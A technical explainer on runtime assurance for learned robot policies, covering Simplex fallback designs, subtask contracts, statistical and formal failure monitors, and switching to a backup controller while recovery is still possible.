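# Runtime fallbacks for learned subtask policies that break their contracts

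## Subtask contracts and the Simplex design

A runtime fallback is a safeguard for a machine that normally runs under a capable but unproven controller. A monitor watches the machine, and a simpler backup controller takes over when something goes wrong. Engineers developed this design, called Simplex, in the 1990s for industrial and defence systems. The broader term today is runtime assurance. More recently, the design has been used with controllers learned from data or practice, whose behaviour is hard to predict and harder to prove correct.

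A learned controller, or *policy*, is a rule that maps what a robot or program has observed so far to its next action. Reinforcement learning finds this rule by trial and error, favouring actions that led to a high numerical reward. A single policy for a long job is difficult to train and check, so designers often divide the job into *subtasks* with one learned policy each. For each subtask, they write a *contract* that specifies where the policy may start and what it must achieve from there.

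### What a subtask contract contains

Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, build the contract from four items:

- an entry set *I*, the states in which the subtask may start;
- an exit set *F*, the states in which it must end;
- a time limit *T*;
- a minimum success probability *p*.

Let *σ*(*s*) be the probability that the policy, started in state *s*, reaches *F* within time *T*. The policy satisfies the contract if *σ*(*s*) ≥ *p* for every state *s* in *I*, so a good average over starting states is not enough. A run ends when the system first reaches *F* or after time *T*, whichever comes first.

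Their own example is a labyrinth with lava in some of the rooms. Each subtask crosses one room, and the whole system must reach the goal with probability at least 0.95. For any two subtasks to fit together, the exit set of one must either lie entirely inside the entry set of the other or not overlap with it. The same next subtasks are then available wherever in its exit set a policy stops. If every policy satisfies its contract, the individual probabilities give a lower bound on the probability that the whole task succeeds.

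Now take a robot that fetches parcels in an office. Its job has four subtasks: drive to the shelf, pick up the parcel, drive to the desk, and hand the parcel over. With invented but plausible numbers, the contract for driving to the desk might look like this:

| Item | Drive to desk |
|---|---|
| Entry set *I* | Robot at rest within 0.5 m of the shelf, parcel in the gripper, arm folded, battery above 20% |
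| Assumed during the run | The corridor door stays open and the parcel stays in the gripper |
| Safety condition | The robot never touches a person or an obstacle |
| Exit set *F* | Robot at rest within 0.3 m of the desk, parcel in the gripper |
| Time limit *T* | 120 seconds |
| Success probability *p* | At least 0.95 from every state in *I* |

The pick-up policy has to finish inside this entry set. If it sometimes ends with the arm still extended, the sequence can fail even if each subtask is reliable by itself.

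Two rows of the table, the safety condition and the assumption about the door, go beyond the four items. The designer can include the safety condition in the definition of success, so that a run with a collision counts as a failure, as a run that touches the lava does in the labyrinth. The door assumption is harder to fit in, because the entry set can require the door to be open at the start but doesn't ensure that it stays open. The designer can either count a closing door among the 5% of permitted failures or list the assumption in the contract as a *precondition*, which is an assumption about the state and surroundings when the subtask starts or while it runs.

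Contracts also make components interchangeable. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) applies them to teams of agents, so that a designer can replace one component with another that satisfies the same contract without rechecking whether the team will still complete its task. A backup controller could replace the learned policy in this way if it satisfied the policy's contract, but most backup controllers do much less than the contract requires. They also take over in the middle of a subtask, from states that may be outside the entry set and therefore not covered by the contract.

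### How a contract breaks in deployment

The simplest breach is a false precondition. The parcel may be missing from the gripper when the robot sets off, or somebody may close the corridor door halfway through the drive. *Physical AI* (2026) assigns the first case to admission checks, which establish that a skill can start, and the second to execution monitoring, which determines whether its assumptions continue to hold. The policy has not failed in either case, because the contract guarantees nothing once its condition is false, though the policy may still succeed.

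A safety condition may also be about to fail, as when a robot is heading for someone who has stepped out of an office and must start braking within half a second to avoid hitting them. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that checks some conditions before each robot action and others after it, and permanently halts the robot on any violation. Checking after the action is suitable when a violation does little harm at first, but a monitor must predict a collision early enough to prevent it.

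A subtask can also stall, as when a cart blocks the corridor and the robot edges forward and back in front of it. Every precondition holds and nobody is in danger, but the parcel is not getting any closer to the desk. The deadline can become impossible to meet long before it arrives. If the desk is 40 m away and the robot's top speed is 0.5 m/s, the drive takes at least 80 seconds, so a robot still at the shelf after 41 seconds can no longer meet a 120-second limit. A *progress condition* catches stalls by requiring the subtask to advance at a stated rate or finish by a stated time. *DynaHarness* (2026), a control layer for robot agents, uses similar arithmetic to prevent a skill from starting if it cannot finish within its budget.

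Recent robot systems put several of these checks into one contract. In *FRAMES* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, a subtask's contract lists preconditions, a success condition and failure conditions. About once a second, a monitoring model compares current camera images with those from the start of the skill. If it classifies the skill as failed, the system stops the skill and activates a recovery component.

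The remaining breach is a true success rate below *p*. A single run cannot reveal it, because a run either succeeds or fails and the contract permits both. A policy with a true rate of 0.95 meets its contract but still fails one delivery in twenty, while a policy with a true rate of 0.80 breaks the contract but still succeeds four times out of five. A failed delivery is four times as likely under the worse policy (0.20 against 0.05), which is a reason for suspicion but not proof. A successful delivery is almost as likely under the worse policy as under the better one (0.80 against 0.95), so it is very weak evidence that the contract holds.

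An operator can tell the 0.95 policy from the 0.80 policy over many runs. Suppose the operator rejects any policy that fails 3 or more of 20 deliveries. The operator would then wrongly reject the 0.95 policy about 8% of the time and accept the 0.80 policy about 21% of the time. With 100 deliveries and a threshold of 11 failures, both error rates fall to around 1% or less. These figures assume that runs are independent and conditions stay the same, neither of which is certain in a working office.

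An average success rate can hide a broken contract, because the contract requires the rate to hold from *every* entry state. In *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021) estimate *p* from trial runs of the trained policy and note that a single constant cannot capture a probability that varies with the entry state. Suppose the delivery robot succeeds 99% of the time from most positions but only 60% of the time when it starts facing the wall, which happens in one delivery out of twenty. Its average is about 97%, above the required 95%, but it still breaks the contract because its success rate from the wall-facing starts is too low.

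A monitor that watches one run can react only to signs that this run is in trouble. A low success rate shows up in the records of many deliveries, and the remedy is to retrain the policy or revise the plan. Neary and colleagues revise the plan during development. When a policy falls short of its *p*, they use its estimated success rate to recompute what the other subtasks must achieve.

### Safety, liveness and bounded liveness

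Computer scientists have names for the different kinds of breach a monitor can detect, based on what it would take to prove that each has happened.

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, such as a robot touching a person. A finite run can violate it, and nothing that happens afterward can repair the violation. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) write safety requirements as a set of allowed states that the system must never leave. For two aircraft in formation, this set could be all the states in which they are at least 30 m apart.

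A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, as in "the robot eventually delivers the parcel". No finite run can violate it, because a robot that has stood in the corridor for an hour might still deliver the parcel tomorrow. A monitor that waits for proof of a violation will therefore never report one.

Adding a deadline to a liveness property gives *bounded liveness*, as in "the robot delivers the parcel within ten minutes". If ten minutes pass without a delivery, the property has definitely been violated. A subtask contract is a bounded liveness property with a probability attached, and the time limit *T* is its deadline.

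Formally, bounded liveness is a kind of safety property, since a finite run can violate it. The separate name is still useful because fallbacks affect bounded liveness very differently from other safety properties. If the backup controller stops the delivery robot, it protects the people in the corridor, but the parcel will be late unless the robot soon moves again.

### The original Simplex design

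Simplex began as a solution to a problem with software upgrades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a better production process. Installing it required only small changes to the control software, but the technician who wrote that software had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped the whole process. The line manager therefore did not want the improvement. The same caution kept outdated software running in many industrial and defence systems.

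The standard protection at the time was to run identical copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. This guards against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program, which every copy shares. It also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old majority outvotes the new version and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

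The Simplex design evaluates a new controller by its effect on the physical system. Two controllers may send quite different commands and both be acceptable, as long as the system stays within its requirements. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it. Audience members rewrote the control software while it ran and added bugs of their own choosing. Their changes could improve on the original control performance but could not make it worse.

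*The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process. A companion article from the same year, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, derives the logic that picks a controller in each sampling period and detects faults from the path of the physical system through its possible states.

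Lui Sha gave the design its best-known form in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It has three parts:

- a complex, high-performance controller, which normally runs the system (the *advanced controller* in the Simplex literature, and here the learned policy);
- a simple, high-assurance controller, which engineers can verify (the backup controller);
- decision logic, which keeps the system within the region that the simple controller can handle and otherwise gives that controller command.

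The decision logic does two jobs that are easier to study separately. A *monitor* checks whether the contract still holds, and a *switching rule* selects which controller acts. The rule has to switch to the backup controller while that controller can still recover, just as a driver has to brake early enough to stop before a wall.

The 2001 article uses a small model to argue against spending the money on several good controllers instead. Foo sets out the model in a slide presentation also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A program's failure rate rises with its complexity *C* and falls with the development effort *E*, so its reliability over a mission of fixed length is *R* = e^(−*C*/*E*) in suitable units. With *C* = 1 and *E* = 10, one program has a reliability of 0.90. If three teams split the same effort, the reliability of each program drops to 0.74, and a majority vote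 of the three works with probability 0.83, even if their faults are wholly independent. The model is crude and its units are arbitrary, but it shows how diversity can lower reliability when the budget is fixed, and why Sha put the effort into a small core that engineers can get right.

### Why the complex controller needs no proof

*Verified* means proved to have a stated property under a stated model of the system. Passing a million tests does not make a controller verified. Simplex requires the backup controller and the decision logic to be verified, but not the complex controller. Sha explains why in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, using an example about sorting a list.

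Suppose programmers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one. They can still run the fast program under three restrictions. It may rearrange the items in the list but not add, delete or alter any. A timer limits how long it may take. When it finishes, a simple check goes through the list once to see whether it is sorted. If the fast program runs out of time or the check fails, the slow program sorts the list. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does. The proof does not depend on how the fast program works, and Sha notes that a human could do its job instead.

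The timer in this example monitors bounded liveness. With it, the whole system's worst-case finishing time is the fast program's time limit plus the time taken by the check and the slow program.

Controlling a physical machine is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's design therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still keep the system stable from the state the command would produce. If it could, the command is allowed, even if it is incorrect. If the command might lead to instability, the decision logic rejects it. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which have been used for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions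 in which the secondary one is stable.

The slow sorting program still does the entire job, only later, whereas a controller that keeps a machine stable may do none of the machine's job. The argument that the complex controller needs no proof covers exactly the properties that the backup controller and the checks can together ensure. For the delivery robot, those may well include "touch nobody" but not "reach the desk".

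The argument also depends on three conditions that Sha lists: faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple component or the architecture around it, the simple component must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed possible. A learned policy that can exhaust the processor or overwrite the monitor's memory defeats the design even if it never sends a bad command.

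Later systems kept the asymmetry. The United States Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in F-16s since 2014, monitors the pilot, a controller that nobody could verify. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds before the system levelled the wings and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues also think such designs suit software that changes often, because engineers can replace the primary controller without repeating the safety verification. They add that the fallback is meant to increase confidence in safety and does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

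### Simplex around foundation models

The newest candidates for the complex controller are foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data. Some of them turn camera images and spoken instructions into robot movements. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for machines that contain such models. Before deployment, the agenda covers system architecture, testing and verification. A runtime layer with a Simplex design then uses the results of all three while the machine operates.

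The central idea is to separate *capability* from *authority*. The foundation model proposes actions, but it may carry them out only while the monitor finds that certain conditions hold. These include the assumptions in the contracts, the safety conditions that engineers have verified, and distance from situations where the system has failed in testing. For small violations, the layer can block or modify a single action, which is called *shielding*. For serious ones, it switches to a verified controller, which might brake, hover in place or continue at reduced speed. Zheng and colleagues accept a less capable controller in exchange for predictability.

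The work is an agenda, so it reports no experiment with the full design, but it does describe the design's weak points. A threshold set by testing still rests on empirical evidence, even inside a formally verified monitor. The monitor also depends on a description of the world that neural networks help to produce. If perception leaves a pedestrian out of that description, all the later reasoning can be formally correct but still wrong about the street. For the delivery robot, the assumption that the corridor door stays open is useful only if the robot can detect whether the door is open.

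## Detecting a broken precondition or stalled progress

Before a learned policy starts a subtask, the monitor must check that the current state is in the entry set *I*. If the designer has written *I* as a list of measurable conditions, this takes a few comparisons. For the delivery robot's drive to the desk, the monitor reads its speed and distance from the shelf, the gripper sensor, the arm's joint angles and the battery charge. The policy starts only if every reading is within its limit. Some comparisons must continue during the drive, because the contract also assumes that the parcel stays in the gripper and the corridor door stays open.

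The comparisons themselves are easy. The hard part is getting trustworthy values to compare, since the robot knows its surroundings only through its sensors.

### Entry tests on an estimated state

Suppose the robot measures its distance from the shelf as 0.45 m, with an error of up to 0.1 m. The true distance could be anything from 0.35 m to 0.55 m, but the contract allows at most 0.5 m. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) addresses this problem for machines such as aircraft and trains by requiring a controller's decision to be safe for every true value consistent with the measurement. Under the same rule, the delivery robot may start only if it measures 0.4 m or less. This prevents it from starting too far away, but also rules out some starts that the contract allows. For example, a robot 0.42 m from the shelf may measure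 0.45 m and have to move closer.

This works only if the error has a known limit. Mitsch and Platzer assume that sensor error never exceeds a stated amount, and they leave faulty readings to other software. A camera system has no such limit. The neural network that locates the parcel may be accurate to a centimetre in most images and then detect a parcel in an empty gripper, so no single error bound usefully describes both cases.

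The designer has to rely on a probability. If 99% of the starts that pass the test are actually in *I*, and the policy succeeds with probability at least 0.95 from every state in *I*, the subtask succeeds with probability at least 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94, slightly less than the contract promises. The 99% is also only an estimate from test images, and it may not hold next winter if the lighting in the corridor changes.

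### Unfamiliar inputs as a substitute

For many learned policies, nobody can write down *I*. A parcel-picking policy trained on camera images and human demonstrations works from some set of starting scenes, but that set can't be described in metres and degrees. A common substitute is a detector of unfamiliar inputs. A neural network condenses each camera image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and the detector measures how far the current embedding is from those of earlier successful runs. If the distance is large, the detector treats the scene as outside the entry set.

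Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) tested this substitute in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, using a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. They changed the size and proportions of the box beyond anything in the demonstrations, and the policy still succeeded in 41% of the runs. Three embedding detectors raised an alarm in every run, so they caught every failure but could not distinguish failures from successes. In a second task, pushing a block into position, an embedding detector did well because the unfamiliar scenes were mostly the ones in which the policy failed.

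Although an unfamiliar input shows that past experience gives no grounds for trusting the policy, it is much weaker evidence that the policy will fail. Unfamiliarity alone may justify refusing to start a safety-critical subtask, but a general-purpose robot constantly encounters new scenes and would rarely get anything done if it refused to start in all of them.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can also make the opposite error, missing a false precondition because the scene is familiar. For example, a robot's cameras show the same scene whether its battery is at 5% or fully charged. An explicit test is better for any condition that has its own sensor, and the detector should cover only the remaining conditions.

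### Setting the threshold from successful runs

A detector of this kind produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. *Conformal calibration* is a statistical method for choosing that threshold from successful runs alone. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. Run the policy under normal conditions and collect *M* successful runs.
2. For each run, note the highest score that the detector gave at any moment.
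3. Sort these *M* values and take the *k*-th smallest as the threshold, where *k* is (*M* + 1)(1 − *δ*) rounded up and *δ* is the acceptable false-alarm rate.

With 19 runs and *δ* = 0.05, *k* is 19, so the threshold is the highest score in any of the 19 runs. A new successful run causes a false alarm only if its highest score exceeds that threshold. If the new run comes from the same conditions as the others, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the top score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5%. This holds regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is.

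The number of runs limits how strict the bound can be. With ten successful runs, the number Agia and colleagues used on a real robot, the bound cannot go below 1 in 11, or about 9%. The 5% in the example is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the engineers might have collected. About one such set in seven (0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135) gives a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 10%.

Taking the highest score of each run matters because a monitor may check a run hundreds of times. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, most successful runs would eventually trigger one. Agia and colleagues avoid this by keeping a running total of the scores, which is always highest at the end of the run, and calibrating on the final total. Another method uses a threshold that varies with time, set at the average score of the successful runs at each moment plus a margin wide enough for a new successful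 run to stay below it for the whole run with probability 1 − *δ*. This suits scores that normally rise during a task.

The bound limits the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, but it does not limit missed failures. A detector that outputs random numbers would pass the same calibration and then catch about 5% of failures. Agia and colleagues point out that a guarantee about detection would also require failed runs.

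The bound also does not limit the share of alarms that are false. Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 trips, of which 950 would succeed, and its detector has a 5% false-alarm rate and catches 80% of failures. It raises about 48 false alarms and 40 correct ones. Whether it is worth acting on alarms that are wrong more often than right depends on the downsides of switching to the fallback.

### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

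The calibration argument fails when the new run comes from different conditions than the calibration runs. If the engineers calibrated the detector by day and the robot now drives at night, the detector's scores may all shift upward, and the 5% bound on false alarms would no longer hold. A downward shift would cause fewer false alarms but could hide failures.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for vision-language-action models, the foundation models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The experiments set the detector's threshold on one group of tasks and tested it on tasks that were new to the detector. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen limit on two of five benchmarks but was higher on the other three. None of the other detectors tested kept to the limit on every benchmark either.

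One response is to include altered conditions in the calibration. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) extend the SAFE detector this way. They add distracting objects to the scene, reword the instructions and rerun the policy, then use these runs both to train the detector and to set its threshold. They test the detector under larger changes, including new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

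The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, and has a maximum of 1. For one policy on a real robot, the average F1 score over nine threshold settings rose from 0.41 with the original detector to 0.54 with the altered runs. For a second policy it rose from 0.75 to 0.81. The altered runs clearly help, but for the first policy the detector still does worse than predicting failure every time. These policies failed so often in the tests that predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73 for the first policy and 0.77 for the second.

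Rajaprakash and colleagues say that their method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes. Engineers can collect more runs to calibrate for the changes they anticipate, but a deployed robot will also encounter changes they did not anticipate.

### Checking motion against the model in the proof

Some preconditions are assumptions about physics. A proof that the delivery robot can stop in time assumes a certain braking strength, and a wet floor makes that assumption false even though every condition in the entry set still holds. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives monitors that compare a machine's real motion with the model used in its safety proof.

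In their example, the water level *x* in a tank must stay between 0 and a maximum *m*. A controller sets the net inflow *f*, between −1 and 1 litre per second, and decides again after at most *ε* seconds. The proof requires *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*ε*, so that the tank cannot overflow before the next decision. If a 10-litre tank contains 9 litres and the controller decides every 2 seconds, the net inflow may be at most 0.5 litres per second.

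The obvious monitor would raise an alarm when *x* exceeds *m*, but by then the tank has overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer use three earlier checks:

- The *controller monitor* checks each command before it reaches the valves. If an unverified controller requests 0.8 litres per second, the monitor discards the command and substitutes a safe one.
- The *model monitor* compares successive measurements. After 2 seconds of inflow at 0.3 litres per second, the tank should contain 9.6 litres. If the sensor reads 9.9, something outside the model is adding water, and the safety proof no longer applies.
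- The *prediction monitor* allows for such a deviation in advance. If the real inflow could exceed the command by 0.15 litres per second, a command of 0.5 might bring the level to 10.3 litres within 2 seconds, so the monitor rejects it. A command of 0.3 could bring it to 9.9 at most, which is still safe.

The prediction monitor is necessary because the model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened. The approach also requires someone to specify how large the deviation can be, because no monitor can guarantee safety if the real machine can depart from the model by any amount.

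Mitsch and Platzer produce ModelPlex's monitoring formulas with a theorem prover because it is easy to make small mistakes when writing them by hand. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex monitors with those in Simplex. Both kinds monitor an unverified controller, but ModelPlex monitors come with a proof of correctness and check the physical model as well as the controller's commands.

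When sensor readings contain error, an entry test must hold for every possible true value. For the model monitor, Mitsch and Platzer require only that some possible true values fit the model, since otherwise ordinary sensor noise would cause constant alarms. This weaker test can miss slow drift. In one of their examples, an aircraft must avoid another flying at constant speed, and it measures that speed with an error of up to 0.1. Suppose the readings are 0.50, 0.62 and 0.74. Neighbouring readings differ by only 0.12, so a constant speed could explain either pair. It could not explain all three, because the first reading allows at most 0.60 and the last requires at least 0.64. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a running estimate that carries forward the limits from earlier readings, which catches the drift.

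All this protects only safety. A tank controller that always keeps the net inflow at zero passes every ModelPlex check but never fills the tank.

### Timeouts, time to go and certificates

Detecting a stall requires some measure of how far the subtask has advanced. For the drive to the desk, this can be the length of the remaining route. As before, the desk is 40 m away, the top speed is 0.5 m/s and the time limit is 120 seconds. Suppose the robot normally drives at 0.4 m/s and gets stuck behind a cart after 50 seconds, with 20 m to go.

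A plain *timeout* raises an alarm at 120 seconds, when the deadline passes. It needs no measure of progress and never raises a false alarm, but the alarm comes too late for a fallback to meet the deadline.

The monitor can raise an alarm before the timeout by comparing the remaining time with a lower bound on the *time to go*. The last 20 m take 40 seconds at top speed, so no controller can deliver the parcel on time once fewer than 40 seconds remain. This alarm comes just after 80 seconds and is as certain as the timeout, provided that the distance and top speed are correct. The monitor can then cancel the delivery early or tell the person waiting, but it is too late to meet the deadline.

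To give a warning while the deadline can still be met, the monitor has to check for steady progress. A *certificate function* *V* assigns every state a nonnegative number, which must fall by at least a fixed amount *c* at each step until the subtask reaches its exit set. Since *V* cannot fall below zero, a subtask that satisfies this rule can last at most *V*₀/*c* steps, where *V*₀ is the starting value. Proving that the learned policy always satisfies the rule would guarantee that it never stalls. Without such a proof, the monitor checks the rule during the run.

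Let *V* be the remaining route in metres and *c* = 0.35 m per second be the minimum rate at which it must fall. A 40 m drive then takes at most 40/0.35 ≈ 114 seconds, which is within the limit. In the seconds before the robot reaches the cart, *V* falls from 20.8 to 20.4 to 20.0. One second later, at 51 seconds, *V* is still 20.0 and the monitor raises an alarm.

That is often too early. A robot that waits two seconds for somebody to pass breaks the rule even though it will still arrive on time. Measurement error may also cause false alarms during a normal drive. If each distance reading can be wrong by 0.1 m, a true advance of 0.4 m can look like 0.2 m.

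A more lenient rule compares the robot's progress with a schedule. It requires the remaining route at time *t* to be at most 42 − 0.35*t* metres, which reaches zero at 120 seconds. When the robot meets the cart, it is 4.5 m ahead of schedule, so it can stand still for almost 13 seconds before the alarm goes off. At that point, 57 seconds remain for a drive that takes 40 seconds at top speed.

| Check | Condition for an alarm | Time of the alarm |
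|---|---|---|
| Timeout | More than 120 s have passed | 120 s |
| Time to go | Less time remains than the route takes at 0.5 m/s | Just after 80 s |
| Schedule | Remaining route is longer than 42 − 0.35*t* metres | 63 s |
| Certificate, checked every second | Remaining route fell by less than 0.35 m | 51 s |

The two later alarms prove that the contract is broken. The two earlier ones are only warnings, and some will be false, but they leave time for another controller to intervene.

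### Learned failure detectors

Many subtasks have no measure of progress equivalent to the length of the remaining route. Progress in unfolding a cloth is hard to express as a distance, and a robot that is about to drop a cup may be very close to finishing. Researchers have therefore trained or prompted neural networks to judge whether a run is going wrong.

Sentinel (Agia et al., 2024) combines two detectors. The first checks for erratic behaviour. At each decision, the policy plans several actions ahead, carries out the first few and plans again, so successive plans overlap in time. The plans for the overlapping period are similar when the policy is working and keep changing when it is failing. Even a sound policy may choose at random between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, so the detector samples many plans at each decision and compares them as a set with those from the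 previous decision. It adds up the differences and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold calibrated on successful runs.

A robot that stands still makes consistent plans, so this detector misses many stalls. The second detector is a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. It receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and it determines whether the robot is failing. The video history was essential. When the model, GPT-4o, received only one image, it classified every run in the box-closing task as a failure. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer a question about video, which is too slow to prevent a collision but tolerable for a stall.

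In simulated tests in which most failures were a lack of progress, the consistency detector alone caught 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, and the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. Agia and colleagues also tested the detectors on a real robot's attempts to push a chair, ten successful and ten failed. The consistency detector caught eight failures and the vision-language model nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. This is encouraging, but a detector that catches only 75% of failures would catch all ten about once in eighteen such tests. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) keeps the division into erratic and stalled behaviour.

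*SAFE* needs less computation. At each step, a small network uses the internal activity of the robot's policy to estimate how likely the run is to fail. The network is trained on complete runs labeled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when things went wrong. The estimate adds less than a millisecond to each decision, whereas sampling ten plans instead of one slowed one policy by half and made another take more than twice as long.

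The usual measure for such detectors is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. SAFE averaged 0.78 on simulated tasks outside its training set, compared with 0.74 for the best competing method. The test on a real robot arm covered 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each. No method exceeded 0.64 on the unseen tasks in that test.

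In one of the simulators used in these experiments, a successful run ends when the task is complete, while a failed run continues to the time limit. A detector that only measured elapsed time would therefore separate successes from failures perfectly without having learned anything about the task. The SAFE comparison corrects for this by cutting all runs of a task to the length of the shortest. In a study without such a correction, a detector may score high only because failed runs last longer.

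For a fallback, early warning matters more than accuracy over the whole run. In *AEGIS*, Chen (2026) trains and tests a similar detector on only the first 30% of each run. It scores 0.76 on one set of simulated tasks, with an uncertainty range of 0.70 to 0.84. Its alarms bring in a stronger policy, which rescued 10.1% of the runs the original policy would have lost. Chen also reports that an early version performed no better than guessing because a programming error had connected it to a signal that did not change during the run. A monitor broken in this way still produces scores that look normal, so engineers should test monitors on known failures before relying on them.

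*CalVLA* (2026) trains the policy's own confidence on task outcomes instead of using a separate detector. This confidence separates failures from successes better than several alternatives that leave the policy unchanged, but it has no clear advantage over a simple linear function of the policy's internal activations. The policy's average success rate also fell, which is a serious drawback even if failure detection improves.

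*FRAMES*, from September 2026, comes closest to monitoring a subtask contract, because it checks each skill against written conditions. For each check, the monitoring model receives three images from the start of the skill, three from the present, and a summary of what has moved or come into contact since the skill started. It then classifies the skill as in progress, succeeded or failed.

The test used a simulated humanoid robot and five tasks, each with ten failed and ten successful runs. People steered the robot through the skills, so the results reflect only the monitor's performance.

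| Task | Failures caught | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp and lift a box | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Keep hold of a box | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Approach a box without touching it | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Lift the red box, not the blue one | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Put the box on the correct pad | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Total | 48 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

In both missed failures, the model still labeled the grasp "in progress" after the skill had ended. Treating "in progress" as a failure once the time is up would have caught both. In the three rejected approaches, the robot's hands looked close to the box but did not touch it. Overall, the monitor rejected 8% of successful runs. At that rate, if errors were independent, a task with four subtasks would be needlessly interrupted at least once in about 28% of otherwise successful runs. FRAMES has not yet evaluated the complete recovery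 loop.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park et al., 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, separates formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence. FRAMES has only empirical evidence, from 100 runs in one simulator. A conformal threshold adds a statistical bound on false alarms, as long as conditions stay the same. A ModelPlex monitor offers a proof, but only if someone can write down the machine's physics.

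### Failures outside the contract

Even a perfect monitor can check only what the contract specifies. With the red and blue boxes in FRAMES, for example, lifting the blue box is a failure if the success condition requires lifting the red one, but a success if it requires only lifting a box.

In FRAMES, the language model that plans the task also writes the contract for each skill. If it misinterprets the instruction, for example by selecting the blue box when the user meant another one, it will choose the wrong skill and write a matching contract, so the monitor will not detect the error. A contract from a separate source, such as a person or a second model that reads the original instruction, would be less likely to repeat the planner's error.

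An error can also remain hidden for several subtasks. Kim and colleagues describe tasks in which every step looks competent, but an early mistake becomes apparent only at a later contact. The delivery robot might grip a parcel by its loose lid, pass the exit test for picking it up, and drop it in the corridor. When a whole task fails, *FRAMES* still records the subtasks that seemed to succeed in its memory, but it excludes those records when it later looks up past experience, because their success may have been temporary or mistaken.

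Measures of progress have a similar weakness, since they can improve even when the robot is no closer to completing its task. Suppose somebody closes the corridor door when the robot is 15 m away from it. The robot drives on at 0.4 m/s and its distance to the desk keeps falling, so it passes the time-to-go, schedule and certificate checks for more than 37 seconds, although the distance no longer indicates whether it will arrive. None of the checks begins to register a problem until the robot stops at the door.

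A better measure is the length of the shortest open route. When the door closes, that length might jump from 30 m to 65 m because the robot has to detour through another corridor. At top speed the new route takes 130 seconds, more than the whole time limit, so the time-to-go check raises an alarm immediately. This requires the robot to notice the closed door from 15 m away.

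## Switching while recovery is still possible

An alarm is useful only if the backup controller still has room to act. A warehouse robot driving towards a wall at 2 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by 2 m/s every second, needs one second and 1 m to stop. If the monitor raises the alarm when the robot is half a metre from the wall, the robot has not touched anything and every safety condition in its contract still holds. But it will hit the wall at about 1.4 m/s even if the backup controller brakes as hard as it can.

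To switch in time, the rule needs to know from which states the backup controller can still prevent a violation.

### The recoverable set

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as *admissible* if it satisfies all the safety constraints. The *recoverable set* is a subset of the admissible states. If the backup controller takes over while the machine is in this set, the machine stays in it, and therefore violates no safety constraint, for as long as that controller is in charge.

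The warehouse robot's state consists of its distance *d* from the wall and its speed *v*. Every state with *d* > 0 is admissible. If the backup controller brakes at a rate *b*, the robot stops after *v*²/(2*b*) metres, so the recoverable states are those with *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*). With *b* = 2 m/s², the robot needs at least 1 m at 2 m/s and 2.25 m at 3 m/s.

The gap between the two sets contains the states in which a collision is inevitable but has not happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour.

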